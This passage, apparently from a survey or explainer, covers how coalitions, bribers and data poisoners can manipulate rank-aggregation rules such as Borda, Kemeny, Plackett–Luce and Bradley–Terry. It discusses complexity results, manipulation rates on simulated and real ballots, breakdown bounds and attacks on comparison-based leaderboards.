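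If a coalition wants a particular ranking, $X$, to be the Kemeny result, each member should submit $X$, as Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra show. Replacing any other ballot $L$ with $X$ lowers the total distance of $X$ by $d(L,X)$. By the triangle inequality, it can't lower the total of any other ranking by more than that. So if any set of ballots from the coalition would make $X$ a Kemeny ranking, submitting $X$ will too. In the six-voter example, the sixth voter should therefore submit A, B, C, D, which brings the contest between A and B to 3–3 and ties the desired ranking for the smallest total distance. Under Borda, the same honest ballot leaves B in first place, and finding a coalition's best ballots for a given ranking is NP-hard.

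Deciding whether submitting $X$ will succeed is as hard as checking whether a given ranking is a Kemeny ranking. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra proved that this check is coNP-complete, so only a "no" answer has a short proof, namely a better ranking. But liars don't have to know in advance whether they will succeed, because they can submit $X$ and wait for the organisers to compute the result.

The goal may instead be to put one alternative first, whatever comes below it. All the liars can still cast the same ballot, and this ballot can be the final result itself. When enough of Paul's supporters bury Peter in Condorcet's election, their shared ballot of Paul, Jack, Peter becomes the Kemeny ranking. But in general the liars have to find a suitable order for the other alternatives. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra conjecture that this problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.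 They proved it only for a variant of the related Slater rule in which some alternatives carry more weight than others. The Slater rule counts reversed majorities without regard to their size. De Haan proved the same level of hardness for a more general form of Kemeny, in which people vote on logically connected statements, but this doesn't imply the same hardness for rankings.

A poisoner may also want to lower a ranking's total distance to the ballots, perhaps to make it look more popular. Jain and Thakur (2026), in *Bribery's Influence on Ranked Aggregation*, give polynomial-time algorithms for doing this by paying voters to replace their ballots, paying for swaps of neighbouring alternatives, or paying to delete ballots. These problems are easy because each ballot adds separately to the total, and no other ranking matters. Choosing which ballots to replace is like packing a bag with the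 most valuable items that fit, where each ballot's weight is its price and its value is its distance from the target ranking.

Lowering a ranking's total distance from the ballots doesn't necessarily make it win. In an example from Jain and Thakur, three voters submit A, B, C, two submit A, C, B, and one submits C, B, A. The poisoner can delete one ballot and wants A, C, B to win, which is tied with A, B, C at a total distance of 5. Deleting the C, B, A ballot lowers the target's total to 3, but A, B, C falls to 2 and wins. Deleting an A, B, C ballot lowers the target's total only to 4, but the target wins because A, B, C stays at 5.

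| Goal | Borda | Kemeny |
|---|---|---|
| A given ranking | NP-complete for a coalition | Submit that ranking; predicting success is coNP-complete |
| A given winner | Polynomial for one liar, NP-complete for two | Conjectured complete for the second level |
| A lower distance for a given ranking | Not part of the rule | Polynomial for replacing, swapping or deleting |

Jain and Thakur also list the problem of deleting ballots to reach a given Kemeny ranking as complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, but this is only a conjecture in the work they cite.

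### Averaging and Plackett–Luce

Averaging offers no such protection. A voter can rate each alternative separately, so the best way to help a favourite is to give it the highest rating and every rival the lowest. Let $S_f$ be the favourite's total from everyone else, and $S_i$ the total of rival $i$. On a scale from 0 to 10, $\ell$ liars can make the favourite win outright if and only if

$$S_f+10\ell>S_i\quad\text{for every rival } i.$$

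Under Plackett–Luce, a liar can test a ballot by adding it to the data and refitting the model, which takes little computation because the log-likelihood is concave. Finding the best ballots for a coalition is harder because there are $m!$ possible rankings. Whether this problem is NP-hard appears to be an open question.

For Bradley–Terry, the difficulty depends on whether people submit complete rankings or compare two models at a time. If they submit complete rankings, Bradley–Terry produces the Borda order, so the hardness result for two liars and the greedy methods both carry over. Visitors to a leaderboard, however, compare only two models at a time. With 100 models there are 9,900 possible votes, so an attacker could test each one by adding it to the data and refitting Bradley–Terry.

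*Sequential Manipulation against Rank Aggregation* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who inserts comparisons as the data come in, but can't change earlier votes or foresee later ones. The attacker chooses comparisons to bring the result close to a target ranking with little effort. Ma and colleagues prove that their method approaches the best possible performance in the long run for attackers with complete knowledge, and they offer a more cautious version for less informed attackers. They test the attacks on HodgeRank and Rank Centrality, which estimate strengths from comparisons without maximum likelihood, so the results don't directly cover the maximum likelihood fit that leaderboards usually use.

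### Why hardness is weak protection

An NP-hardness proof shows only that some cases are hard, and those cases can be very unlike real elections. Peters's construction turns a network of ten points into three ballots that each rank at least 878 million alternatives.

With few alternatives, liars can try every possible lie. An annotator who compares two answers has only one. Under Borda with four alternatives, only six ballots put the favourite first. Ten liars can divide themselves among these in 3,003 ways, and 100 liars in about 97 million, which a computer can check quickly. Under Kemeny all the liars can cast the same ballot, so with five alternatives they need to test only 24 ballots, however large the coalition. With ten alternatives they need to test 362,880, which takes a few billion simple steps in total. With 20 they would have to test more than $10^{17}$, so they would need a faster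 method.

There are often simple ways to find a successful lie. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026) proves that, in one class of large random elections, a coalition can manipulate Kemeny with high probability by having all its members cast the same ballot.

Some of the difficulty also comes from having to bribe whole voters. Suppose a briber can dictate a voter's entire ballot by paying that voter's price. Finding the cheapest way to make an alternative win under Borda is then NP-hard. But *Continuous Computational Social Choice* (Koutecký, Melissinos and colleagues, 2026) shows that it takes polynomial time if the briber can buy fractions of voters. Each bribed ballot puts the briber's favourite first and ranks the rivals from least to most dangerous, much as in the greedy method. If a large electorate contains only a few types of voter, rounding the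 solution to whole voters should change only a small share of the ballots.

Fractions don't help with every problem. Borda bribery remains NP-hard if each swap on a ballot has its own price. Kemeny bribery also remains hard, because copying every ballot many times leaves the Kemeny result unchanged, so computing the result is no easier in a large electorate than in a small one. The organisers face the same difficulty, and if they have software that can compute the Kemeny result for a given election, a liar can use it to test a false ballot.

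Complexity may still matter to people who work out their votes by hand. Under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly removes the alternative with the fewest first places, finding a successful lie is NP-complete even for one voter. *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* (2026) cites experimental evidence that the effort of working out such a lie can deter people from trying. Burying under Borda takes far less thought, since a voter needs to know only which rival is strongest.

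## How often manipulation succeeds in simulated and real ballots

The worst cases behind the incentive ratios require exact or near ties, and the hardness proofs use elections unlike any real one. To estimate how often manipulation would work in more ordinary elections, researchers generate random profiles or collect real ballots and compute a rule's *manipulation rate*, the share of profiles that a coalition could manipulate. A profile counts as manipulable if the voters who prefer some alternative to the honest winner could make that alternative win by changing their ballots while everyone else votes honestly.

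The manipulation rate depends heavily on where the profiles come from. In the simplest random model, *Impartial Culture*, each voter is equally likely to have any ranking. This model is poor for comparing rules because, under many of them, the manipulation rate approaches 100 percent as the electorate grows. Real voters also agree with one another far more than voters in this model do.

### A threshold of agreement

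In 1967, Oliver Williamson and Thomas Sargent proposed a model with some agreement among voters, now called *Perturbed Culture*. Each voter has a shared reference ranking with probability $\theta$, and otherwise a random ranking. At $\theta=0$ this is Impartial Culture, and at $\theta=1$ all voters agree.

Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, proved that plurality has a threshold in this model. As the electorate grows, the manipulation rate approaches 100 percent if $\theta$ is below the threshold and zero if it is above. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* extends the result to most standard rules that use rankings, including Borda and Kemeny. A lower threshold is better because manipulation then becomes rare in large electorates even when voters agree less.

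| Rule | Threshold for $m$ alternatives | $m=3$ | $m=5$ | $m=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | $(m-2)/(m+1)$ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Kemeny | $(m-2)/(4m-5)$ | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Copeland | 1/4 for $m\ge5$ | Depends on tie-break | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Plurality | $(m-2)/(3m-2)$ | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Instant-runoff | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If half of a large electorate shares the reference ranking of ten alternatives, a coalition can almost always change the Borda winner but almost never the Kemeny winner. The threshold share above which manipulation almost never succeeds approaches 1 for Borda as the number of alternatives grows, but never exceeds 1/4 for Kemeny. Bradley–Terry fitted to complete rankings has the same threshold as Borda because it gives the same order. Reducing each comparison to its majority result before the fit, which produces Copeland's rule, would halve that threshold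 with five alternatives.

The change at the threshold is sharp because, in a large electorate, the random voters spread almost evenly over all possible rankings. Nearly every profile then resembles the average one, so coalitions can manipulate either almost all profiles or almost none. In small electorates the rate falls gradually as $\theta$ rises. Durand simulated plurality elections, with a million profiles for each combination of $\theta$ and electorate size, and found that the fall steepened as the number of voters grew. Away from the threshold, the rate approaches its limit exponentially fast as the electorate grows.

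### Why safe majorities protect Kemeny

An example with 1,000 voters and five alternatives shows where the two formulas come from. Let 400 voters hold the reference ranking A, B, C, D, E, and let the other 600 split evenly among all 120 possible rankings. Each alternative then beats every alternative below it in the reference ranking by 700 votes to 300. Suppose the 300 voters who prefer B to A all bury A by reporting B, E, D, C, A.

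| Borda points | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone honest | 2,800 | 2,400 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| 300 voters bury A | 2,500 | 2,700 | 1,700 | 1,600 | 1,500 |

A loses 100 votes against each of C, D and E, and B gains 100 against each of them. That is a swing of 600 points, which is more than A's honest lead of 400. In general, A's honest lead is $\theta$ points per voter, and the lie is worth $(1-\theta)/3$ points per voter for each of the $m-2$ other alternatives. The coalition therefore wins if

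$$\theta<\frac{(m-2)(1-\theta)}{3},$$

which rearranges to Borda's threshold.

Under Kemeny, the same lie does not change the winner. A still beats B by 700 to 300, and although its wins over C, D and E shrink from 700–300 to 600–400, it remains the Condorcet winner, which Kemeny always ranks first. Under Borda, A loses 100 points for each of the three smaller wins.

B's supporters cannot overturn A's majority over C if more than half of all voters rank A above both B and C. None of these voters wants B to beat A, so none will join the coalition. In this model, their share is $\theta+(1-\theta)/3$, which is more than half whenever $\theta$ exceeds 1/4, however many alternatives there are.

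Kemeny can survive even when some majorities are not safe. Suppose only 220 of the 1,000 voters have the reference ranking. Burying then makes A lose to C, D and E by 40 votes each, but A still beats B by 220. The ranking B, E, D, C, A goes against only one majority, A's 220-vote majority over B. The ranking A, B, E, D, C goes against only the three majorities of 40 votes, or 120 in total, so it has the smaller total distance and A wins. The coalition succeeds only if the defeats it creates for A outweigh A's majority over B:

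$$\theta<\frac{(m-2)(1-4\theta)}{3}.$$

This rearranges to Kemeny's threshold. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* defines a *Set-Safe Condorcet Winner* as an alternative whose majorities pass this test against every rival, and proves that no coalition can manipulate Kemeny when one exists. The proof applies to any profile, including those from real ballots.

### Film ratings and local elections

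*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* tests the predictions on two collections of real ballots, because real electorates don't consist of one block of identical voters and a random remainder. The first collection is based on Netflix users' star ratings of films, grouped into 2,243 profiles with 3 to 11 films and at least 1,000 voters each. The second contains ballots that FairVote collected from 162 American elections, most of them local. Both collections contain ties or unranked candidates, and repeatedly putting these in random order produced 11,215 film profiles and 10,044 election profiles. For each profile and rule, a program searched for a successful coalition or a proof that none exists.

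With five alternatives, the order of the rules by manipulability in both collections was nearly the same as the thresholds predicted, with Borda more manipulable than Kemeny. Kemeny's rate was within half a percentage point of the rates of Baldwin and Nanson, two rules that eliminate alternatives with low Borda scores in rounds and have the same threshold as Kemeny. On the film ratings, Kemeny matched plurality with three alternatives and did better with more. Borda matched Black's rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise, but did worse than it as the number of films grew.

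Manipulation rates differ greatly between the collections. In 41 percent of the election profiles but only 7 percent of the film profiles, all the winner's majorities are safe in the simple sense above, so no coalition can manipulate any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner. Kemeny is such a rule, so its rate can't exceed 59 percent on the elections or 93 percent on the films. Black's rule comes close to both limits. Borda does no better than Black's rule on the films, so a coalition could change the Borda winner in roughly nine film profiles out of ten. Instant-runoff stayed below 12 percent on the films for every number of alternatives.

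In every profile where some coalition could succeed under Borda, its members only had to move the favourite to the top and the honest winner to the bottom, leaving the rest of their ballots unchanged. The NP-hardness of coordinating a Borda coalition therefore gave no protection here, as the success of the greedy methods would suggest.

Because ties were broken at random, the order of the rules deserves more trust than the rates. Netflix ratings run from one to five stars, so if a user rates eleven films, at least seven must share a rating with another film. Voters in the FairVote elections could often rank only about three candidates. Much of the lower part of many ballots is therefore random, and Borda counts every position there.

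### Coalition size and the square root of the electorate

A manipulation rate counts a profile as vulnerable even if hundreds of thousands of people would have to lie. In the 1,000-voter example, 141 well-chosen coalition members would be enough to make B the Borda winner, but that is still 14 percent of the electorate. Durand acknowledges that coalitions may struggle to coordinate and can't bind their members to an agreement.

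Xia (2022), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, calculated how the chance of success depends on the coalition's size. With $n$ voters whose rankings are completely random, the probability that some coalition of at most $k$ voters can gain by lying is, up to a constant factor,

$$\min\left(\frac{k}{\sqrt n},\,1\right).$$

The square root appears for the same reason as in coin tossing. The number of heads in $n$ tosses typically differs from $n/2$ by an amount proportional to $\sqrt n$, and when votes are random, the gap between the leading alternatives is also typically proportional to $\sqrt n$. A coalition of $k$ voters can close a gap proportional to $k$. Each additional member therefore raises the chance of success by the constant times about one percentage point with 10,000 voters, or about a tenth of a point with a million.

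The formula covers Borda and several other rules, including Copeland. Kemeny isn't one of them, but two more general results give it the same rate of growth. Xia proved an upper bound with this rate for every rule that finds the winner by comparing weighted counts of ballots, as Kemeny does when it compares total distances. Xia had earlier proved a matching lower bound for all rules that always elect a Condorcet winner, including Kemeny. The formula can't show whether Borda or Kemeny is safer because it leaves out the constants, where any difference lies. These constants may grow exponentially with the number of alternatives.

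The same formula gives the chance that altering $k$ ballots could change the winner, whatever the voters' real preferences. With random votes, a data poisoner therefore has at most a constant-factor advantage over a strategic coalition of the same size. If someone can first corrupt a fixed share of the ballots, however small, the chance of success no longer shrinks as the electorate grows. For example, one percent of a million ballots is 10,000, which is ten times the square root of a million.

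All this assumes that the leading alternatives are nearly tied. If the example with 1,000 voters had a million voters in the same proportions, B's supporters would need about 141,000 liars under Borda, so a coalition of 1,000 would have practically no chance. In a large public vote, the size of the lead under honest voting matters much more than the formula for random votes suggests.

### One voter with partial information

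Close contests are more common in small groups, so a single voter who misreports their ranking can change the result. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, tested how much such a voter could gain without seeing the other ballots. They trained more than 100,000 neural networks of 26 sizes to vote strategically in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 alternatives.

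Each network received the liar's own utilities and one of six kinds of information about the election:

- the number of first places each alternative had;
- the order of those numbers;
- the winner if everyone voted honestly;
- who beat whom head to head;
- the order of the head-to-head margins by size;
- the margins themselves.

The network then gave a probability to every possible ballot (720 with six alternatives). Training rewarded it for choosing a ballot that was best for the liar given everyone else's votes. Holliday and colleagues then let it vote in new elections and measured the liar's average gain over honest voting, as a share of the difference in utility between the liar's best and worst alternatives. A lie that left the liar worse off counted as a loss. For comparison, they calculated the gain of an ideal liar who knew every ballot.

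The elections came from three random models. In one, each voter's utilities were random numbers. In another, voters and alternatives were points on a plane, and voters preferred closer alternatives. The third was the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely as its Kendall tau distance from a central ranking grows.

Borda was among the easiest rules to exploit. Knowing only who won each head-to-head contest was enough to manipulate it, and knowing the margins helped further. Learning to manipulate Borda took smaller networks than learning to manipulate Stable Voting, a rule that always elects a Condorcet winner when one exists. Knowing only the first-place counts was much less useful, and with six alternatives it gave little or no gain under Borda.

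Minimax and Split Cycle were the most resistant to manipulation overall. Minimax picks the alternative whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, and Split Cycle discards the weakest majority in each cycle. When voters were modeled as points on a plane, even the best networks could not gain by lying under Minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson. In the other two voter models, large enough networks found some gain under every rule. They learned to manipulate Nanson even though finding a successful lie under it is NP-hard in general, which isn't surprising with only six alternatives.

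With limited information, the networks gained little under instant-runoff, although an ideal manipulator could gain more under it than under some other rules. Black's rule was easier to manipulate than the other rules that always elect a Condorcet winner when one exists, because it uses Borda when there is a cycle.

Of the eight rules Holliday and colleagues tested, only Borda is among the four compared here. Their results for Minimax also apply to Kemeny when there are three alternatives and an odd number of voters, because the two rules then always pick the same winner. If there is a cycle, both discard its weakest majority. With more alternatives the two can differ, and Minimax has the lower threshold in the Perturbed Culture model, at 1/7 for any number of alternatives.

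*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) tests language models as voters in 600 elections, exactly half of which are designed so that a voter can gain by lying. The benchmark measures whether a model finds those profitable lies and votes honestly in the other elections. Because the half-and-half split was chosen by design, the results don't measure how often voters can gain by lying.

### Ratings, Plackett–Luce and whole rankings

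The Perturbed Culture results don't cover ratings, but part of the calculation carries over to averaging. If honest voters spread their ratings evenly from 10 for their favourite to 0 for their last choice, each mean is a rescaled Borda score. A coalition that rates B at 10 and every other alternative at 0 then moves A and B as it would under Borda, so the threshold is the same. With other ratings, the threshold could be higher or lower.

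*Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013) compared eight rules in simulations by how often no coalition could gain by voting dishonestly. Instant-runoff was the least vulnerable, while Borda and range voting, which averages ratings, were among the most vulnerable. On the Netflix and FairVote ballots, coalitions can manipulate averaging more often than they can manipulate any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner, so the rate for averaging is above 93 percent on the films and above 59 percent on the elections.

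Solving the Plackett–Luce likelihood equations for three alternatives shows that if everyone who prefers B to A reports B, C, A, then B overtakes A whenever $\theta$ is below about 0.30, compared with 0.25 for Borda and 0.14 for Kemeny. This agrees with the seven-voter example, in which fewer lies were enough to manipulate Plackett–Luce than Borda, but it doesn't cover longer rankings.

All these studies also assume that only one side lies. They leave out contests in which A's supporters respond by burying B.

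Finally, the studies count only manipulations that change the winner. A company may gain a good deal by moving its model from eighth to fifth place on a leaderboard, but manipulation rates leave out such changes. In the example with 1,000 voters, C's supporters could push B out of second place under Borda in the same way that B's supporters moved B ahead of A, because B's lead over C is also 400 points. If A remained first, the studies would record no manipulation. Kemeny's advantage in these counts therefore may not extend to the whole ranking, and some results on how many ballots it takes to change a whole ranking suggest that Kemeny does worse there.

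## How large a share of poisoned rankings changes the result

Unlike a strategic voter, a data poisoner may be able to overwrite any ballot, including those of people who would never join a coalition. Durand's thresholds count only voters who would gain from a lie, so they don't bound what a poisoner can do. The relevant measure is the share of the data the attacker has to corrupt to change the result.

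### The breakdown function

Statisticians have long rated estimators by how much bad data they can absorb. Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, carried the idea over to rankings. Let $p$ be the honest collection of ballots, $q$ a corrupted one and $T$ the rule. The *breakdown function* is

$$\varepsilon^{*}(\delta)=\inf\Big\{\varepsilon>0:\ \sup_{q:\,\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\le\varepsilon} d\big(T(p),T(q)\big)\ge\delta\Big\}.$$

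Here $\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$ is the share of ballots one would have to replace to turn $p$ into $q$, and $d$ is the Kendall tau distance divided by the number of pairs. At $\delta=1$ the attacker reverses the entire resulting ranking.

With two alternatives, Borda, Kemeny and Plackett–Luce all rank the majority's favourite first. If 60 percent of voters prefer A, replacing 10 percent of the ballots, all from A's supporters, with ballots for B produces a tie. An attacker who can only add ballots needs 20 for every 100 honest ones, or a sixth of the final total. Averaging ratings can require a much smaller share. Suppose the same voters each rate their favourite 10 and the other alternative 8. A's average is then only 0.4 points higher than B's. Replacing one A supporter's ratings with 0 for A and 10 for B shifts the difference between those two ratings by 12 points, so replacing about 3.3 percent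 of voters' ratings this way produces a tie.

Differences between the other rules appear with three or more alternatives. Suppose the honest voters are unanimous, with A first and B second. The attacker replaces some ballots with fakes that put B first, A last and the rest in their honest order. B draws level with A at these shares:

| Rule | Three alternatives | Four alternatives |
|---|---|---|
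| Averaging (honest ratings of 10 for A, 8 for B) | 17% | 17% |
| Plackett–Luce | 31% | 22% |
| Borda | 33% | 25% |
| Kemeny | 50% | 50% |

If every honest ballot ranks A first and B second, and every fake ranks B first and A last, then under Borda with $m$ alternatives each fake cancels $m-1$ honest ballots. B therefore ties with A when fakes make up $1/m$ of the total. With ten alternatives, an attacker who controls just over a tenth of the data can overturn the unanimous choice of the honest voters. Under Kemeny, a fake ballot counts as one vote in the contest between A and B, however many alternatives there are.

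### Bounds for Kemeny and its relatives

Goibert and colleagues study *ranking medians*, which are rankings with the smallest average distance to the ballots. The median is the Kemeny ranking if distance is measured by Kendall tau, the Borda order if it is measured by squared differences in rank position, and the footrule median if it is measured by absolute differences.

For Kemeny, they derive an upper bound from one particular attack. The attacker takes ballots that match the honest result $K$ and replaces them with its exact reverse. Let $S$ be a ranking at least $\delta$ away from $K$, let $N$ be one that is closer, and write $\bar d$ for average distance to the honest ballots. The bound is

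$$\varepsilon^{+}(\delta)=\min_{S}\ \max_{N}\ \frac{\bar d(S)-\bar d(N)}{d(K,S)-d(K,N)}.$$

The numerator is the gap the attacker has to close, and the denominator measures how much each reversed ballot helps. The formula counts a replaced ballot twice, once for the removal and once for the addition, so with two alternatives and a 60–40 split it gives 20 percent, although replacing 10 percent of the ballots is enough. The bound holds only if there are enough ballots identical to $K$ for the attacker to replace.

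The lower bound applies to every ranking median. It is a similar gap divided by the most any one ballot could contribute to that gap, so the bound holds whatever the attacker submits.

In an example with four alternatives, corrupting less than 5 percent of the distribution lets an attacker reverse more than half of the pairs in the Kemeny ranking. The formula counts each replaced ballot twice, so this means replacing less than 2.5 percent of the ballots.

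Two ballots can reverse the whole ranking when voters are almost evenly split. Suppose 51 voters submit A, B, C and 49 submit C, B, A. Kemeny and Borda both return A, B, C, but if an attacker reverses two of the 51 ballots, both return C, B, A. Plackett–Luce changes less. Before the attack it ranks B first, with a strength of about 0.41, because A and C are each last on about half the ballots. The same two fake ballots only swap A and C. To move C above B as well, an attacker who submits C, A, B has to replace nine ballots. In the unanimous electorate, though, fewer fake ballots changed the Plackett–Luce result than the Borda result, so how resistant Plackett–Luce is compared with the other rules depends on the profile.

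Goibert and colleagues conclude that no choice of distance makes the median more robust in every case. Their evidence is a plot of the bounds, but for Borda and the footrule median it shows only the lower bound, which can't establish that a rule is fragile. The conclusion does hold for Borda and Kemeny. Kemeny is more robust than Borda in the unanimous electorate but less robust on Condorcet's 81 ballots, where replacing one ballot changes the Kemeny winner. Under Borda, Paul leads Peter by 8 points on those ballots. Reversing a ballot of Paul, Jack, Peter reduces the lead by 4, so two reversals produce a tie and the attacker needs three to put Peter first.

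How close the alternatives are matters more than which of these rules is used. Goibert and colleagues computed the Kemeny breakdown function for three kinds of population. When the population was nearly uniform, a small change was enough to reverse the whole ranking. When it was nearly unanimous, the attacker needed a large share of the rankings. When it was concentrated on two rankings that differ only in one neighbouring pair, that pair was easy to flip, even though the voters agreed about everything else. A seller who buys fake reviews to get above close competitors is in this last position, and a few votes can change the top of a chatbot leaderboard for the same reason.

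### Allowing ties

A Kemeny ranking has to place C above D even if voters prefer C by only 51 to 49. Goibert and colleagues propose allowing ties in the result. Their method, Downward Merge, starts from the Kemeny ranking and a threshold $\theta$. It finds the groups of neighbouring alternatives in which every pair is within $\theta$ of an even split, merges the group with the largest departure from an even split into a tie, and repeats until no more groups can be merged.

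If 51 ballots rank four items A, B, C, D and 49 rank them A, B, D, C, an attacker can put D above C under Kemeny by replacing two ballots. With a threshold of 5 percentage points, Downward Merge ranks the original ballots as A, then B, then C and D tied. To put D above C, the attacker must then replace seven ballots, so that D leads by 56 to 44. The tie increases the average disagreement with a ballot only slightly, from 0.49 pairs to 0.50, if a tie counts as half a reversed pair.

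The experiments show the same pattern, though all of them use four alternatives. When two neighbouring rankings dominated the population, ties made the result much harder to change, with a negligible loss of accuracy. The same happened when random Plackett–Luce models generated the ballots, though these tests don't measure how robust the Plackett–Luce fit is. In nearly uniform and nearly unanimous populations, the method did no better than Kemeny. At the highest threshold, all the alternatives are tied, so attackers can't change the result, but it is also uninformative.

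Part of the gain comes from how the experiments count changes. Their main measure records a change only if the attacker disturbs a strict order, so splitting a tie doesn't count. In the example, that raises the share needed to register a change from about 1 percent to 45 percent, where A and B become close enough to merge. But five fake ballots are enough to leave C alone in third place, and a company whose model was tied for first would notice if that tie were split. Goibert and colleagues also define a symmetric measure that counts a split tie as half a pair.

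Ties can't remove every close call, because two items can each be nearly tied with a third but not with each other. In another of their examples, B beats C with 52 percent, C beats D with 51 percent, and B beats D with 70 percent, so a threshold of 2 points can't merge all three. Downward Merge ties B with C and leaves D below them, but an attacker can still change that result by replacing slightly more than 1 percent of the ballots.

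If an attacker may have replaced up to 5 percent of the ballots, an observed majority of 54 percent could have been between 49 and 59 percent before the attack, so nobody can tell from the votes on that pair alone which alternative was ahead. A threshold of 5 points leaves such pairs unordered.

### Reversed ballots and aimed ballots

*Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of poisoned rankings in a network with no central vote counter. Each voter converts their ranking into numbers. Connected voters repeatedly average their numbers until everyone has nearly the same ones, then each voter uses them to compute the Borda or Copeland order. Poisoned voters follow the same procedure but start from a false ranking, which the averaging spreads through the network.

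The honest rankings came from a Mallows model in which each reversed pair multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.6. Neighbours in the true ranking appear in the right order on 62.5 percent of honest ballots. Every poisoned ballot was the exact reverse of the true ranking. The table shows the smallest poisoned share at which at least one simulated run got a pair wrong. The lowest share tested was 1 percent.

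| Alternatives | Borda, 250 voters | Copeland, 250 voters | Borda, 500 voters | Copeland, 500 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.5% | 6.5% | 12.0% | 10.2% |
| 7 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 6.5% | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| 15 | 1.0% | 4.7% | 15.7% | 8.3% |

With 100 voters, every entry was 1 percent, but the poisoned rankings may have contributed little to this. In a few of every thousand samples of 100 honest ballots, the majority ranks a given neighbouring pair in the wrong order by chance. With a thousand runs and several such pairs, at least one run would almost certainly fail without any attack.

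Le Caillec and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the share of poisoned rankings an attacker needs to change the result. For seven alternatives in this model, the bound is about 1.4 percent for Copeland and 1.6 percent for Borda, and it shrinks as alternatives are added. In their simulations, changing the result under either rule took a considerably larger share.

A separate test without the network compared Borda and Kemeny on 100 ballots ranking eight alternatives, with a Mallows factor of 0.5 and 30 percent of the ballots replaced. With random replacements, out of 28 pairs, Borda got an average of 0.25 wrong and Kemeny 0.06. With reversed replacements, the averages were 0.91 for Borda and 0.58 for Kemeny. Le Caillec and colleagues conclude that Kemeny is the most robust of the rules they tested.

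The figures for reversed ballots don't fit the stated settings. Two thirds of honest ballots put a neighbouring pair in the right order, so if 30 percent of all ballots are reversed, the right order gets only about 47 percent of the votes. A Kemeny ranking can't contain a neighbouring pair that a majority of ballots put in the opposite order, so the ranking should almost never be fully correct. But an average of 0.58 errors requires it to be fully correct in at least 42 percent of the trials. In a very large electorate with these settings, Kemeny would get four pairs wrong and Borda none.

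The same model shows how much depends on what the fake ballots contain. If fakes replace honest ballots at random in a large electorate, the first error appears at these shares:

| Fake ballots | Borda | Kemeny |
|---|---|---|
| The true ranking reversed | 39% | 25% |
| The true second first, the true winner last, the rest in order | 8% | 25% |

Reversing ballots is a fairly mild attack on Borda, although Le Caillec and colleagues treat it as the worst case. A reversed ballot puts neighbours only one position apart, so it uses little of the influence that a ballot can have under Borda. An attacker who targets a single pair needs about a fifth as many ballots as one who submits reversed rankings.

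### Attacks on scores estimated from comparisons

Attackers can also corrupt pairwise comparisons. Two studies tested such attacks on HodgeRank and Rank Centrality, which estimate scores without maximum likelihood.

HodgeRank uses least squares. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ beat $j$, it chooses scores $s$ to minimise

$$\sum_{i\ne j} w_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j-1)^2.$$

When the derivatives are zero, each alternative's score differences, weighted by the number of comparisons, add up to its wins minus its losses. So if every pair is compared equally often, HodgeRank gives the Borda order, as Bradley–Terry does.

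Rank Centrality scores each alternative by the long-run share of time a random walker spends there. At each step, the walker tends to move to a rival that often beats the current alternative. If the data fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, these shares are proportional to the model's strengths. Otherwise the methods can disagree. In the earlier seven-voter example with one lie, HodgeRank and Bradley–Terry tie A and B, while Rank Centrality still puts A ahead, by 0.51 to 0.45.

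Ma, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method*, studied an attacker who alters comparisons already collected to make a chosen alternative come first. They used two real datasets. One was a 2002 Irish election with 14 candidates, converted into 652,817 comparisons. The other had 8,017 judgements about which of two photographs showed the older person, about a fifth of them wrong. In some trials the attacker saw only part of the data, or only the resulting order without the scores. The table counts the trials in which the chosen alternative came first.

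| Attack | Election | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| On HodgeRank | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 |
| On Rank Centrality, reversible walk | 12 of 12 | 13 of 15 |
| On Rank Centrality, irreversible walk | 0 of 12 | 5 of 15 |

The last two rows show attacks on the same rule that differ in the kind of walk the attacker uses to plan the changes. Ma and colleagues suggest that the failures of one attack point towards a ranking method that could resist attack. But an organiser can't choose which attack is used, and the other one nearly always worked.

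On the photographs, attacks that succeeded against HodgeRank left the rest of the ranking far from the order the attacker wanted. The correlation between the result and the attacker's full target order was between 0.01 and 0.34, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. An organiser who knew roughly what ranking to expect might notice that the result looked wrong.

These trials can't be placed on a breakdown curve, because Ma and colleagues report the change as a correlation between the original and altered counts, which doesn't measure the share of comparisons that were poisoned. In one simulated case the correlation was 0.999, which they take as a sign that the manipulation was minor. But adding a thousand comparisons to every count would leave the correlation at exactly 1.

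The sequential attack that Ma and colleagues published in 2024 is easier to size. The attacker sees 80 or 90 percent of the honest comparisons as they arrive, and the settings fix the largest number of false ones that the attacker can insert:

| Data | Honest comparisons | Insertions, at most | Share of final data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 10 alternatives | 744 | 375 | 34% |
| Photographs | 8,017 | About 4,000 | 33% |
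| Irish election | 652,817 | About 32,600 | 5% |

On the two real datasets, the attacker tried to move the alternative in second, third or fourth place to the top, and succeeded in all 12 trials against the two methods. In the election, the whole resulting order matched the attacker's target. Random insertions never put the chosen alternative first, but even a crude strategy of inserting only wins for it worked in 6 of the 12 trials. Ma and colleagues set the budgets in advance and did not search for the smallest that works, so the shares in the table are enough to change the result but may be far more than necessary.

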